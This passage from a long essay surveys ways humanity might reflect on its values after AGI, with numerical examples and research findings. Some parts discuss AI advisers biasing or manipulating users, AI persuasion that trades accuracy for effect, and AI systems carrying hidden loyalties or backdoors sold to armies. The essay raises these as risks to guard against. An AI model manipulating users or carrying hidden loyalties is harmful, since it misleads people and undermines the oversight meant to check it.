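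This advice suits a slow transition. If AGI arrives within twenty years, somebody may have to choose procedures before the research is done. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged this and gave it as a reason to start the research early. He also warned of other basins that look similar from inside. A thoughtful dictatorship, for example, might keep reflecting forever, and its procedures could pass every test its members thought to set, but it might still miss what matters because it started from the wrong values.

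### Viatopia

MacAskill (2026) develops this idea most fully in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* He uses "viatopia" for a society that is well placed to end up with a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He thinks humanity can aim for viatopia much as lost travellers can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where to go.

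More precisely, he defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. The best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. If that guarantee is worth 100, a society with a 60% chance of an outcome worth 90 and a 40% chance of one worth 0 has an expected value of 54 and qualifies. If 10 percentage points of that 40% were instead the chance of a disaster worth −100, the expected value would be 44 and the society would not qualify.

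The definition sets no minimum length, but risk can limit the maximum. Suppose a society will reach an outcome worth 90 unless it loses everything first, and there is a 1% chance of that each year. The society is a viatopia only if it can reach that outcome within about 58 years. If the annual chance were 0.1%, it could take almost 590 years and still be one.

MacAskill's provisional list of requirements begins with things that help a society whatever its aims: wealth, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to avoid war and to trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. To choose its direction well, a society should also keep many futures open, help people reflect on their values, organise debate so that better arguments win over time, and make decisions in ways that give people as much as possible of what they value. Finally, it should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn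 these arrangements.

The Long Reflection is one possible form of viatopia. Another is the philosopher Robert Nozick's world of many communities, where each can pursue its own ideal but not impose it on others, and anyone can leave. MacAskill also thinks it unwise to assume that the intermediate state must last a long time, because superintelligence could do a great deal of thinking quickly. A reader of the copy in Forethought's newsletter wondered whether society should stay in viatopia forever, since any final vision might look excellent only because people are too limited to see its faults. Staying would be safer than settling on the wrong vision, but a society that never acted on any conclusion would waste most of the options it had kept open.

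David Mathers, commenting on the essay, asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. His question has a good answer for much of MacAskill's list, because peace and knowledge help with a wide range of aims. The requirement that better arguments win is harder to defend. Wei Dai objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that most people seem to lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He thinks meeting the requirement would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to reason about philosophical questions, that convinced everyone. If he is right, a society would need to solve much of the original problem before it could qualify as a viatopia.

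Another commenter thought competitive markets might be enough if governments broke up monopolies and taxed activities that harm others. Ord replied that even a perfect market can leave one person very rich and billions in misery. Economists call an outcome efficient if nobody can gain without someone else losing, which is a much weaker standard than being good.

Mathers also noticed that the essay did not mention concentration of power. In February 2026 MacAskill told Wiblin that he strongly favours spreading power widely. He understood the case for having very few powerful actors during a dangerous period, when any one of many groups might cause a catastrophe. But he thinks any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would keep them even after reflecting.

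He would rather see several democracies build superintelligence together, because any one of them might become authoritarian but probably not all. Suppose each of five countries has an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian. The chance that all five do is one in 100,000. If they decide by majority vote, the relevant chance is that at least three do, which is about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the risk from relying on one country. However, a shared crisis could push several of them toward authoritarianism together.

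Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests that once developers have built aligned AI at about human level, the leading country could invite every other country to a constitutional convention. The delegates would have a month to decide questions such as who owns resources in space and what rights AI systems have. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year, then negotiate again, and repeat this as many times as necessary. Rulers might use the same staged method to entrench themselves, but here it would give everyone more time to think.

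The convention needs a leader who is willing to call it but too weak to ignore the result. It also needs time, and MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he favours slowing down, or even pausing, when AI systems can do AI research themselves. By then the systems could help with the negotiations, and more people would have noticed what was at stake. But negotiations can give people a reason to tamper with their own values. If delegates planned to tax everyone for a cause everyone cared about slightly, someone able to edit their own mind could stop caring and claim they had no reason to pay. If everyone did this, nobody would want to fund the cause.

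### Asking AI what people would want

Viatopia and decoupling leave people to reach the conclusions themselves. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, proposed that a powerful AI system could instead predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. In his simplest example, a man asks for one of two boxes because he believes it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in the other. A helper who knew this would hand him the other box. Yudkowsky wanted the AI system to do the same with people's wishes about the future of civilisation.

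He said the system should hold back where its predictions were uncertain, where people's wishes conflicted, or where the result was so remote from present views that people could not understand it. It should also need less agreement to prevent something than to do it. For example, if most people would eventually want to redesign the human body but a large minority would strongly object, the system could leave bodies alone.

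In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom described this as one case of a broader approach he called indirect normativity. Designers give the AI system a method for finding out what is good, instead of telling it, and rely on its better judgement to apply the method. As alternatives, he discussed telling the system to do whatever is morally right, or to follow people's extrapolated wishes as long as they were morally permissible. Indirect normativity could let designers build a superintelligence without first finishing moral philosophy or permanently fixing their own moral views in place.

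Extrapolation would require much better alignment on the first day than decoupling does. If Alice's AI system invests badly, she can complain and correct it. A system that predicts what humanity would want has to understand phrases like "the people they wished to be" correctly before it acts on a large scale. Its designers must also decide whose wishes count, such as whether to include animals, future generations and emulations along with people now alive. They could ask the system to make that choice as people would wish, but it would still need an initial group of people to consult.

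Surprising results would be hard to check. If the system reported that humanity would want something most people now find repellent, it might have discovered a moral truth or made a programming error, and ordinary people could not tell which. If they rejected every surprising result, the system could never correct a moral mistake. Very detailed predictions might also require running emulations of people, who could suffer. And if people's extrapolated wishes did not converge, the system would have little to act on.

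Some decisions may also depend on people taking part. An accurate forecast of an election does not make anyone president, because voters still have to vote. If a good society is partly something people create by deliberating together, a prediction of the outcome can't replace the deliberation. Christiano accepted that humanity might one day leave its decisions to AI systems that worked out what people would want, but only many years after this became possible, when the systems no longer seemed strange.

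### Superintelligent advisers

A less drastic approach is to let AI systems do much of the thinking while people still decide what to do. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that such systems might make more progress in a few years than people could in 1,000. Without that much help, people might overlook the best uses of their resources, which could be strange, such as creating unfamiliar kinds of digital minds capable of great joy.

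The essay also illustrates how much can depend on choosing the right moral theory. In its example, a trillion minds have lives barely worth living, each with a welfare of 1. A theory that adds up welfare gives this world a value of plus one trillion, while one that first subtracts a critical level of 2 from each mind's welfare gives it minus one trillion. A civilisation that followed the wrong theory could therefore spend its resources making the universe worse.

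A reader replied that long chains of reasoning are unreliable unless people test them against the world. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, an argument of 100 steps has a 37% chance of containing no mistake, and one of 1,000 steps has a chance of about 0.004%. Thinking faster would not improve these odds. The reader concluded that people should reflect while they expand, and not delay expansion much. The point about testing is good, but volunteers could try new ways of living in communities on Earth, where others could still help them if the experiment went badly.

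On the first day, people would need advisers they could trust, and those advisers could not serve only the rich or a single government. MacAskill told Wiblin that a few people at AI companies already decide how their systems answer questions about politics and ethics. He would give AI systems some broadly shared, prosocial motives and have them help users reflect on their own values without promoting a particular moral view.

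A slight bias would do much more damage in AI advisers that everyone used than in any one human adviser. Suppose the bias persuaded 1% of a view's remaining opponents to accept it each year, and nobody changed back. After fifty years, about 40% of the original opponents would have changed sides, and this would look like an ordinary shift in opinion. Using several advisers from independent developers would make such a bias easier to notice, provided they had not all learned it from the same data.

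### A council of stored minds

Emulation would let people from before the transition judge what came after it. Volunteers from many countries and traditions could have their brains emulated, and an institution could store the emulations and wake them to review major steps, such as a plan to launch probes. An institution that wanted to freeze its values would use the stored minds to reject anything its founders disliked. In a reflective council, members could change their minds, but only after someone had explained the reasons for the change.

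Such a council could notice changes that were too gradual for anyone else to object to. For example, if employers had edited their emulated workers a little more each decade, people born into that society might think the editing was normal. A councillor stored eighty years earlier would probably ask what had happened. The council could also work quickly. At 1,000 times human speed, its members could spend a subjective year on a question in about nine hours.

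The council could add a new group of members at regular intervals to stop its founders from ruling forever. If it began with 100 members and added 100 every ten years, the founders would make up 9% of it after a century and 2% after five centuries. The council could also have the power to delay a decision and make society answer its ancestors' objections, but not to veto the decision permanently.

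A council needs working emulation, legal protection for its members, and a rule that obliges governments to wake it. Preserved brains would not be enough, because nobody can question them. If AGI came first, developers could train AI systems to imitate particular people, but an imitation might invent answers to questions the original never faced.

Whoever runs the computers could corrupt the council without editing any of its members. Suppose the council has a 20% chance of approving some plan each time it hears it. If the operator resets the members after each refusal, so that they don't remember it, and tries again with a slightly different speech, the chance of at least one approval in ten attempts is 89%. Storing copies in rival countries and publishing a record of every session would make this harder, because no operator could then hold a valid session alone.

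### The same four shocks

The table compares the six strategies after four events. An early launch here means one group sends out probes that cannot be recalled.

| Strategy | AGI arrives under one actor | AGI arrives under many | Emulation comes first | Someone launches probes early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | Fails unless the actor shares AI and wealth | Works best here | Works poorly | Protects people's shares only if their AI systems can launch too |
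| Reflective governance | Needs the actor's consent | Works if rivals agree on procedures | Works if rules on copying and voting are ready | Continues on Earth |
| Viatopia | Needs the actor's consent | Works best here | Works if emulations have time to reflect | Survives if the loss is small |
| Extrapolated volition | Works best here, if the actor wants it | Becomes a bargain | Has to wait for AGI | Can't undo the launch |
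| Superintelligent advisers | Help mainly the actor | Work best here | Have to wait for AGI | Can only speed up the response |
| Council of stored minds | Has to wait for emulation, then needs the actor's consent | Has to wait for emulation | Works best here | Continues on Earth |

If one actor controls AGI when it arrives, decoupling fails because nobody else has an AI system able to compete. The actor could hand out secure shares of AI and wealth, but nobody could force them to. Reflective governance and viatopia would require the actor to accept critics, courts or a convention while still strong enough to refuse. Advisers might persuade the actor to accept them, but would otherwise only make the actor wiser. A council would have no members until someone developed emulation, and even then the actor could ignore it. Extrapolation is best suited to this case, because a single system could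 carry out the result without interference from rivals. But the actor would choose whose wishes counted, and might choose only their own.

If many actors control AGI when it arrives, decoupling would have the independent AI systems it was designed around. Power would already be divided, as MacAskill wants for viatopia, although the actors would still have to avoid war. Lasting procedures for reflection would need a treaty, since no single actor could impose them. Rival advisers could expose each other's biases, but they might also compete to persuade. Each power would probably have its AI systems extrapolate the wishes of its own people. Those systems would then have to bargain, so the result would partly reflect each power's strength. Rival states could guard copies of a council against tampering, but only once emulation was possible.

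If emulation comes first, Alice could hire emulated agents to compete for her, but they would be people with their own ambitions, and she could not supervise workers who thought 1,000 times faster than she did. Reflective governance could include emulations if society had already set rules for how they may copy themselves and vote. Viatopia would also require that competition did not leave emulations working every waking hour. Extrapolation and superintelligent advisers need AI that is more capable than any human, and an emulation may only be faster than one. A council of emulations could start work as soon as its members were running.

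An early launch does the least harm to strategies that do not depend on everyone staying within reach. Reflective governance and a council could continue on Earth, though settlers might reject their decisions. Under decoupling, Alice's AI system could launch probes and hold some star systems until she made up her mind. This would protect her share but add to the scramble for space. Christiano did not plan for an early launch because he expected strong global coordination before anyone settled space. Extrapolation and advisers might produce a response within days, but they could not recall a probe built to ignore their commands.

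Whether a society remains a viatopia depends on how much the launchers take. If its expected value is 60, losing a tenth of that to them leaves 54, which is still enough to qualify, but losing a fifth leaves 48, which is too low.

Extrapolated volition works well only if AGI arrives under one well-meaning actor, decoupling works well only if AGI arrives under many, and a council works well only once emulation exists. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that several actors now seem more likely than one, because people can see superintelligence coming and act to stop a rival from getting too far ahead. But he added that his colleague Tom Davidson and others give a 10% to 20% chance to a massive leap once AI automates AI research. Such a leap would make a single winner more likely, so planning only for many actors would be seriously risky.

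Reflective governance and viatopia could survive any of the four events in some form, since neither depends on a particular technology. But they are the vaguest of the six strategies, and people would have to work out most of the details once they knew which event had happened. None of the six works against a single actor who controls AGI and opposes reflection, so people would have to divide power before such an actor could emerge.

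## Would AI-assisted reflection converge, and could its results be trusted?

Even if people divide power in time and everyone has a capable AI adviser, they could think for decades and still disagree, or agree on something mistaken. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse ask whether they would reach a near-best future anyway. They assume that such futures are a narrow target, so a peaceful, rich and well-meaning society that made one or two moral errors could lose most of what it might have achieved.

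People could hit the target in two ways. Most of those with power might come to see what is good and want to bring it about, or a minority might do so and bargain with everyone else. MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survived, was less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

### Why more thought may not bring agreement

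Some readers of early drafts were much more hopeful, and thought even a global dictator would probably work out what was good and do it. People with very different worldviews already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom, and many societies have moved towards liberal and democratic values.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think much of this agreement is about means. Good health helps people feel pleasure and satisfy their preferences, so people who equate welfare with pleasure and people who equate it with satisfied preferences can back the same hospitals. But with enough technology, the first group might want to turn lives into undifferentiated bliss with few preferences left, which the second group would see as a terrible loss. Some agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of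 the practice.

People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so views that are close now could still end up far apart. Similarly, two walkers who set off together in slightly different directions are close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture reflection as a partly random walk through possible moral views. In a simple model, two people start with the same view and each take *n* random steps of length one along a line. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between them is √(2*n*), which is about 14 after 100 steps and 1,414 after a million.

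If each step also takes them 1% of the way towards the correct view, the distance between them levels off at about 10, however long they continue. A longer reflection therefore helps people agree only if something draws them together. But a shared prejudice, or a bias in an AI adviser that everyone used, would draw them together just as well as the truth would, so agreement alone is not good evidence that people have found the right answer.

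Past moral progress does not show that people come to agree because they discover moral truths. Movements against slavery and for civil rights succeeded partly because the victims could protest and organise. Chickens can't do either, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds might also be unable to object if their designers built them never to complain.

AI advisers could correct factual mistakes and logical errors, which cause a good deal of moral disagreement. They might even run billions of simulated reflections for each person. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would act on the results. For example, someone might suspect that long ethical reflection would leave them unable to justify favouring their partner over a stranger, and still buy their partner a birthday present. Other people would accept reflection only within limits, such as the teachings of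 their religion. An adviser could try to explain its reasons, but people might lack the concepts to understand them, as a Sumerian priest would if told about online privacy.

Great wealth might make people more generous, because they would run out of things to buy for themselves, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wishes also have no limit, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

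### With moral facts and without them

Agreement is more likely if moral realism is true, that is, if there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. Better reasoning would then tend to lead people towards the same beliefs. But the truth might be so strange that they would not want to act on it. If moral beliefs always motivate people, those who expect that acting on the truth would require sacrifices may avoid learning it. Otherwise, people can accept the truth without acting on it. Many people, for example, believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

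If there are no such facts, morality may depend on what each person would want after reflection. People would then find it easier to care about doing what is right, but they would have less reason to end up with the same values. Two people who both decided that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of countless unfamiliar experiences are best. With 20 such questions and an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each, they would have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all of them.

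MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt the popular middle position that humans would agree after reflection but aliens and AI systems would not. They think shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same answers to many precise questions. They think it more likely either that something leads very different thinkers to the same view, or that even humans still disagree widely.

If people's views stay far apart even after reflection, each person seems to have a reason to seek power instead of reflecting. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this would achieve very little. Someone who started with a billionth of the world's power and increased it a hundredfold would still have only a ten-millionth. If views converge, the future is worth much more, and the same person could probably do more good by helping to make it safer. This is a good reason for most people not to seek power, but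 a weak one for the head of a leading AI company or a large state.

### Whose reflection, and by what procedure

If there are no moral facts, the result depends on which process of reflection counts. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. The view explains how people can be wrong about their own values. In one of his examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew that it is really an unconscious robot built by aliens.

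Full information might change a person far more than it changes Alfred. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whom he calls galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with tiny, flowing, mirror-like machines that compute something no human can understand, and he warns that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that created galaxy Joe. But people who have been brainwashed may also approve of the result, so his agreement would not show that the process was good.

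Ordinary experiences raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors in logic, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. The change looks like brainwashing to altruists who haven't read the novel, but like insight to the readers it has converted. Carlsmith sees no neutral way to decide whether an ideal process of reflection should include the book.

Giving everyone full information would not be enough, because facts alone do not determine how to weigh conflicting values, and people who learn the same facts in different orders may reach different conclusions. Each person could use whatever reflection procedure they now prefer, but they may be torn between several, and they could never discover that their favourite was a mistake. Letting the idealised self choose the procedure is circular, since even someone reprogrammed to care only about making paperclips would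 approve of the reprogramming. There is also no obvious place to stop, because the reasons for having ten copies of Carlsmith think for a thousand years could also justify having a hundred copies think for a billion.

In a collective reflection, the procedure could decide the result even after everyone's views had settled. Suppose three equal groups rank three futures. The first group prefers A to B to C, the second B to C to A, and the third C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If people vote between two futures and then between the winner and the remaining one, whoever sets the order of the votes can make any of the three win.

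Carlsmith still thinks reflection can be useful. Hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to torture cats or spend all their resources eating bricks, so they could agree to reject many futures without agreeing on the best one. He suggests treating such selves as advisers and keeping the final choice for oneself. One reader of the essay added that people with firm convictions have more to lose by deferring to a process they barely understand. A Long Reflection is therefore more likely to rule out serious mistakes than to produce one aim that everyone should accept.

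### Trading instead of agreeing

People who still disagree might each get most of what they want through moral trade, an exchange that gives parties with different values more of what each values. Suppose two groups are dividing 100 galaxies. One wants a pleasant, familiar society in the Milky Way and cares little about other galaxies. The other consists of total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. The first group gives the Milky Way 90 points and the other 99 galaxies 10 points in total, while the utilitarians give every galaxy one point.

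| Division | Points for the Milky Way group | Points for the utilitarians |
|---|---|---|
| Half of every galaxy each | 50 | 50 |
| The Milky Way to the first group, the other 99 galaxies to the utilitarians | 90 | 99 |
| Nine-tenths of every galaxy to the first group, one-tenth to the utilitarians | 90 | 10 |
| The Milky Way and one other galaxy to the first group, 98 galaxies to the utilitarians | 90.1 | 98 |

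The last two rows show why a minority can do well. The utilitarians start with a tenth of everything, give up their share of the Milky Way and one other galaxy, and end up with almost all they could want. The first group also gains slightly. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent negotiators to find many such bargains, and AI-enforced contracts could lead the parties to trust those bargains.

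Trade achieves much less when both sides want the same resources for different purposes. If each group valued all 100 galaxies equally, one could gain a galaxy only if the other lost it. Two believers who want to worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist. Sometimes, though, one use of a galaxy can serve two aims. If a society of blissful and wise people gave each side 80% of what it wanted from every galaxy, sharing all 100 would be worth 80 galaxies to each side, instead of the 50 each would get from an even split. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that precise, demanding views will often be this compatible.

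Much therefore depends on how many resources people with the right values control before trade begins. The essay's rough guess is that altruists would be ten times as common among people who always want more resources as in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would still be only about one in 100 of the people competing for distant galaxies.

Some people also care about what happens far away. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to remain recognisably human with those who hope for radically different successors. The first group could leave distant galaxies to the successors if it mainly wanted a secure home for humans, but not if it thought that handing any galaxy to inhuman minds was a disaster.

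Political rules can also prevent good trades. A majority could ban something it slightly dislikes even though a minority values it enormously. Timing also matters, because someone who still lacks ordinary comforts might gladly accept them in exchange for a claim on distant galaxies, but once rich might want the galaxies as well. People might therefore accept less in an early bargain, but they would have to make it before they had reflected on what they were giving up.

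### How threats could ruin the bargain

After the trade in the last row, the Milky Way group has one spare galaxy. Suppose it threatens to fill that galaxy with suffering, which the utilitarians consider 100 times as bad as a happy galaxy is good. If the group carries out the threat, the utilitarians' score falls from 98 to −2. If they hand over 90 of their galaxies to prevent it, their score falls to 8. They would rather give up the galaxies, but they lose at least 90 points either way.

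If the utilitarians could prove in advance that they would never give in, a selfish group would have no reason to threaten them. But someone might doubt their resolve and carry out a threat to test it. A law against threats would need an enforcer strong enough to stop them everywhere, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure such a system would be stable or acceptable to all sides. They also suspect that people with the best values would be less willing to make threats, and so might lose resources to people who are more willing.

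The amount of damage from threats depends on which moral view is correct. The table simplifies the cases in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, assuming that people trade and spend a small but meaningful share of resources on carrying out threats.

| What the correct moral view implies | Prospect of a mostly great future | Prospect if society prevents threats |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and goods can readily make up for bads | likely | likely |
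| Value has an upper limit, but bads count for much more than goods | unlikely | much better |
| Goods have an upper limit, and people must add up bads separately | unlikely, and the future may be bad overall | much better |
| Value keeps rising with resources | uncertain, or unlikely if bads count for more | still doubtful |

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that society should try hard to prevent threats, even if this requires considerable sacrifice. They also recommend giving a small share of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since this would take very little from everyone else. They admit that they have not studied threats in depth. Few people write about the subject publicly, partly because doing so could inspire someone to make threats.

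### Human judgement in unfamiliar conditions

People might also reflect sincerely and still end up with corrupted values. Wei Dai's *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* compares people with machine-learning systems, which often fail when conditions differ from those they learned in or when someone designs an input to mislead them. Dai expects human values to have similar weaknesses. Even an AI system that was trying to help might corrupt its users by exposing them to situations and arguments that neither evolution nor culture had prepared them for.

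Dai came to suspect that people judge sensibly only within a small and poorly defined range of conditions. Cults and Nazism may be examples of what human manipulators can already do. One researcher replied that careful reasoning has worked well far outside the conditions in which humans evolved, and that people can often notice when something is wrong. He accepted that instinct and reasoning check each other. But both can fail in the same direction, and a check that stops a human manipulator might not stop a much more capable AI system.

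A commenter thought instinct was the safer guide of the two. If a grand theory says that killing a whole class of people will bring a golden age, people should trust the feeling that mass killing is wrong. That is a good rule for drastic acts, but instinct helps less with wrongs that everyone is used to, such as slavery in Aristotle's time. Dai also suggested letting emulated people reflect in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, safe from manipulation. This would protect them from sudden changes in how they lived, but they would still have to judge unfamiliar questions, such as which digital minds to create.

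Dai also worries that AI will become good at persuasion before it becomes good at philosophy. A developer can measure within minutes whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but there is no agreed way to measure whether an answer in ethics is correct. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, he argues that defending people against AI manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take several decades. Forethought's interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, considers whether AI systems' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. One forum writer estimates a 30% or 40% chance that superintelligence would be good enough at philosophy to avoid catastrophe without special effort, if developers could make it follow their intentions.

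Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* makes a more hopeful proposal, in which philosophers would test AI systems and select those that reasoned best, until some were better at philosophy than any living person. Those systems could then help develop better ones. This avoids having to solve metaphilosophy first, but errors could build up. If each of ten generations preserved 95% of what mattered in the previous one's standards, only about 60% would remain. People would need a way to check later generations without relying entirely on earlier ones.

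### Malevolent and fanatical participants

Some participants may not want a fair reflection. In 2020 David Althaus and Tobias Baumann, who study how to reduce future suffering, warned about leaders with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, Machiavellian or sadistic traits. Althaus later extended the concern to ideological fanatics, who are so certain of their cause that they will do terrible things for it.

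A large reflection would almost certainly include some of these people. If 1% of the population were dangerously malevolent, a random council of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one. If they were five times as common among high officials, a council of 100 officials would have a 99.4% chance.

More intelligence and better advice might not improve sadists or fanatics. A sadist could use an AI adviser to find more effective ways to hurt people, and a fanatic might only ask it how to defend their doctrine. Threats from either would also be more dangerous because they would be easier to believe. Most people would be very reluctant to fill a galaxy with suffering, but a sadist might enjoy it and a fanatic might see it as just punishment.

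But most malevolent people also want money, status and safety, so courts and bargains can influence them. A bargain could easily satisfy a fanatic who only wanted to control a holy place, but not one who wanted to convert everybody. Requiring unanimous agreement would give each of these people a veto, and giving one leader control would be disastrous if the leader were one of them. A council that decided by majority vote and protected minorities could usually still work with a few of them as members.

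### What experiments can tell us

The best-known test of AI-assisted deliberation is a 2024 study of the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted statements that it predicted the whole group would support, the members criticised the leading draft, and the system revised it. The experiments had 5,734 participants. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views often moved closer together. But the system was designed to find statements that people would endorse, and people might endorse something false or unjust.

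Longer discussions among people can have lasting effects. In 2019 James Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 randomly selected American voters together for a long weekend called America in One Room. The voters discussed five national issues in moderated small groups. Compared with a control group, they became less divided on policy and less hostile to the other party. About a year later, they still differed from the control group in political engagement and how they voted.

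Persuasion experiments are more worrying. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In earlier experiments with almost 77,000 people, Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. A change of mind after talking to an AI adviser is therefore weak evidence that the adviser gave good reasons.

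These studies were all far shorter than a reflection lasting decades. A weekend might contain 20 hours of discussion, while someone who spent 1,000 hours a year on moral questions for 30 years would do 1,500 times as much. In the random-walk model, that would leave people almost forty times as far apart if nothing drew them together. The studies also covered current political issues, where participants share many facts and have to live under the same government. They are good evidence that structured discussion can reduce hostility and that AI can help a group find common ground, but much weaker evidence about whether people would agree on the value of digital minds or resist an adviser who had years to influence them.

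Researchers have also tested whether language models identify the same moral considerations as experts. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) re-examined MoReBench, a benchmark for which philosophers listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should cover. Models had done poorly when they wrote open-ended answers. Zhu and Lazar instead asked them to write lists like the philosophers' for 100 dilemmas. An AI judge measured how much of each philosopher's list the model's list covered, giving more weight to important points.

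| Model | Coverage by the model's list | Coverage by its open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |

Eleven models also raised 5,748 points that the philosophers had missed, while the philosophers raised 2,542 that the models had missed. These counts come from 100 dilemmas chosen because the philosophers' lists seemed to contain the most unique points. GPT-5.4 helped judge which points were unique and also had the best result, so the comparison was not fully independent. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's own rule that points should be general. Correcting this raised the models' original scores by 18.4 points on average.

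These results show that models can find relevant considerations, and that earlier tests understated this ability. They are weaker evidence of good judgement. A small model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, covered more of the philosophers' points than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its open-ended answers were much worse. Listing considerations seems easier than weighing them. Lu (2026) argues in *Meta-ethics and AI* that current language models don't reason morally at all, because they can't work out for themselves which principles to follow.

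An AI adviser could help people notice what they had overlooked even if Lu is right. But its advice would have to be consistent, and in one experiment that Zhu and Lazar cite, irrelevant emotional details could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. Anyone who chose how to describe a question to such an adviser could influence the answer without changing the model.

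## What would have to be prepared before the transitions?

AI advisers may soon do much of today's preparatory work faster than people could now. A task therefore needs to be done before AGI or whole-brain emulation arrives only if it can't safely be left to people who will have better advice. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse apply this test in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which lists the problems likely to follow once AI does the research that improves AI.

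### What can be left until later

A sceptic could argue that alignment is the only task, because a superintelligence that does not share people's aims will take over regardless of other preparations, and people can ask one that does to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can be left to AI. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today, for example, will add little once AI can search far faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for tools that reshape people's preferences, because they expect both to come late.

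The argument fails when a problem arises before the help is available. A group could seize a country using AI of only moderate ability, and any superintelligence built there later would take orders from that group. The argument also fails when the opportunity to act ends early. Politicians and chief executives usually keep their jobs for years, so the people in charge when superintelligence arrives may already be in office.

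One inequality covers both cases. Suppose AI advisers arrive in *A* years and let people work *s* times faster. A task that would take *d* years today and that people must finish within *D* years can wait for the advisers only if *A* + *d*/*s* is no more than *D*. The table uses invented figures and assumes advisers arrive in three years.

| Task | Years of work today | Speed-up from advisers | Years until it is too late | Finished if people wait for advisers |
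|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a drug for a disease of old age | 10 | 10 times | 20 | after 4 years, in time |
| Negotiating a treaty on space | 4 | 2 times | 4 | after 5 years, too late |
| Limiting executives' private use of powerful AI | 1 | 4 times | 2 | after 3.25 years, too late |

All three would be ready in time if work began now. AI would speed up the treaty only slightly, because however quickly it drafted the text, governments would still have to persuade their parliaments and one another.

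AGI will probably make today's technical plans obsolete, since an AI system able to design an interstellar probe could also design better rules for probes. But people would still have to adopt those rules, and anyone who had already claimed resources would resist. If a rule is already in force when AGI arrives, those who want to change it have to argue for the change. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that little would be lost by doing much of this preparation, even if an intelligence explosion never comes.

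Some intellectual work will also keep its value longer than the rest. In Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, Owen Cotton-Barratt expects AI to take over experimental alignment research early because it needs much the same skills as ordinary AI research. Deciding what the experiments should measure is harder to automate because nobody has a quick test for progress on it. People can therefore help now by preparing clear questions and good measures for AI systems to use in later research.

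### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Safeguards against a coup come first because plotters could act before AGI arrives. Companies could train their AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and test them for hidden loyalties. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill adds that security rules should limit even senior executives' access, and that several branches of government should oversee military AI.

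Developers also have to settle some hard cases in advance, or they will find out during a crisis how their systems handle them. For example, an AI system may be instructed to follow both the US Constitution and the President. If the President gives an order that might be unconstitutional, the developer needs to have decided how strong the evidence must be before the system refuses.

MacAskill also wants armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose each supplier has an independent 5% chance of selling systems with a hidden backdoor. If an army uses one supplier, there is a 5% chance that somebody could take over all its AI. With three suppliers, the chance that all three are compromised falls to one in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 14%. Using several suppliers therefore helps only if the uncompromised systems can stop the compromised ones, so armies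 would have to plan for that too.

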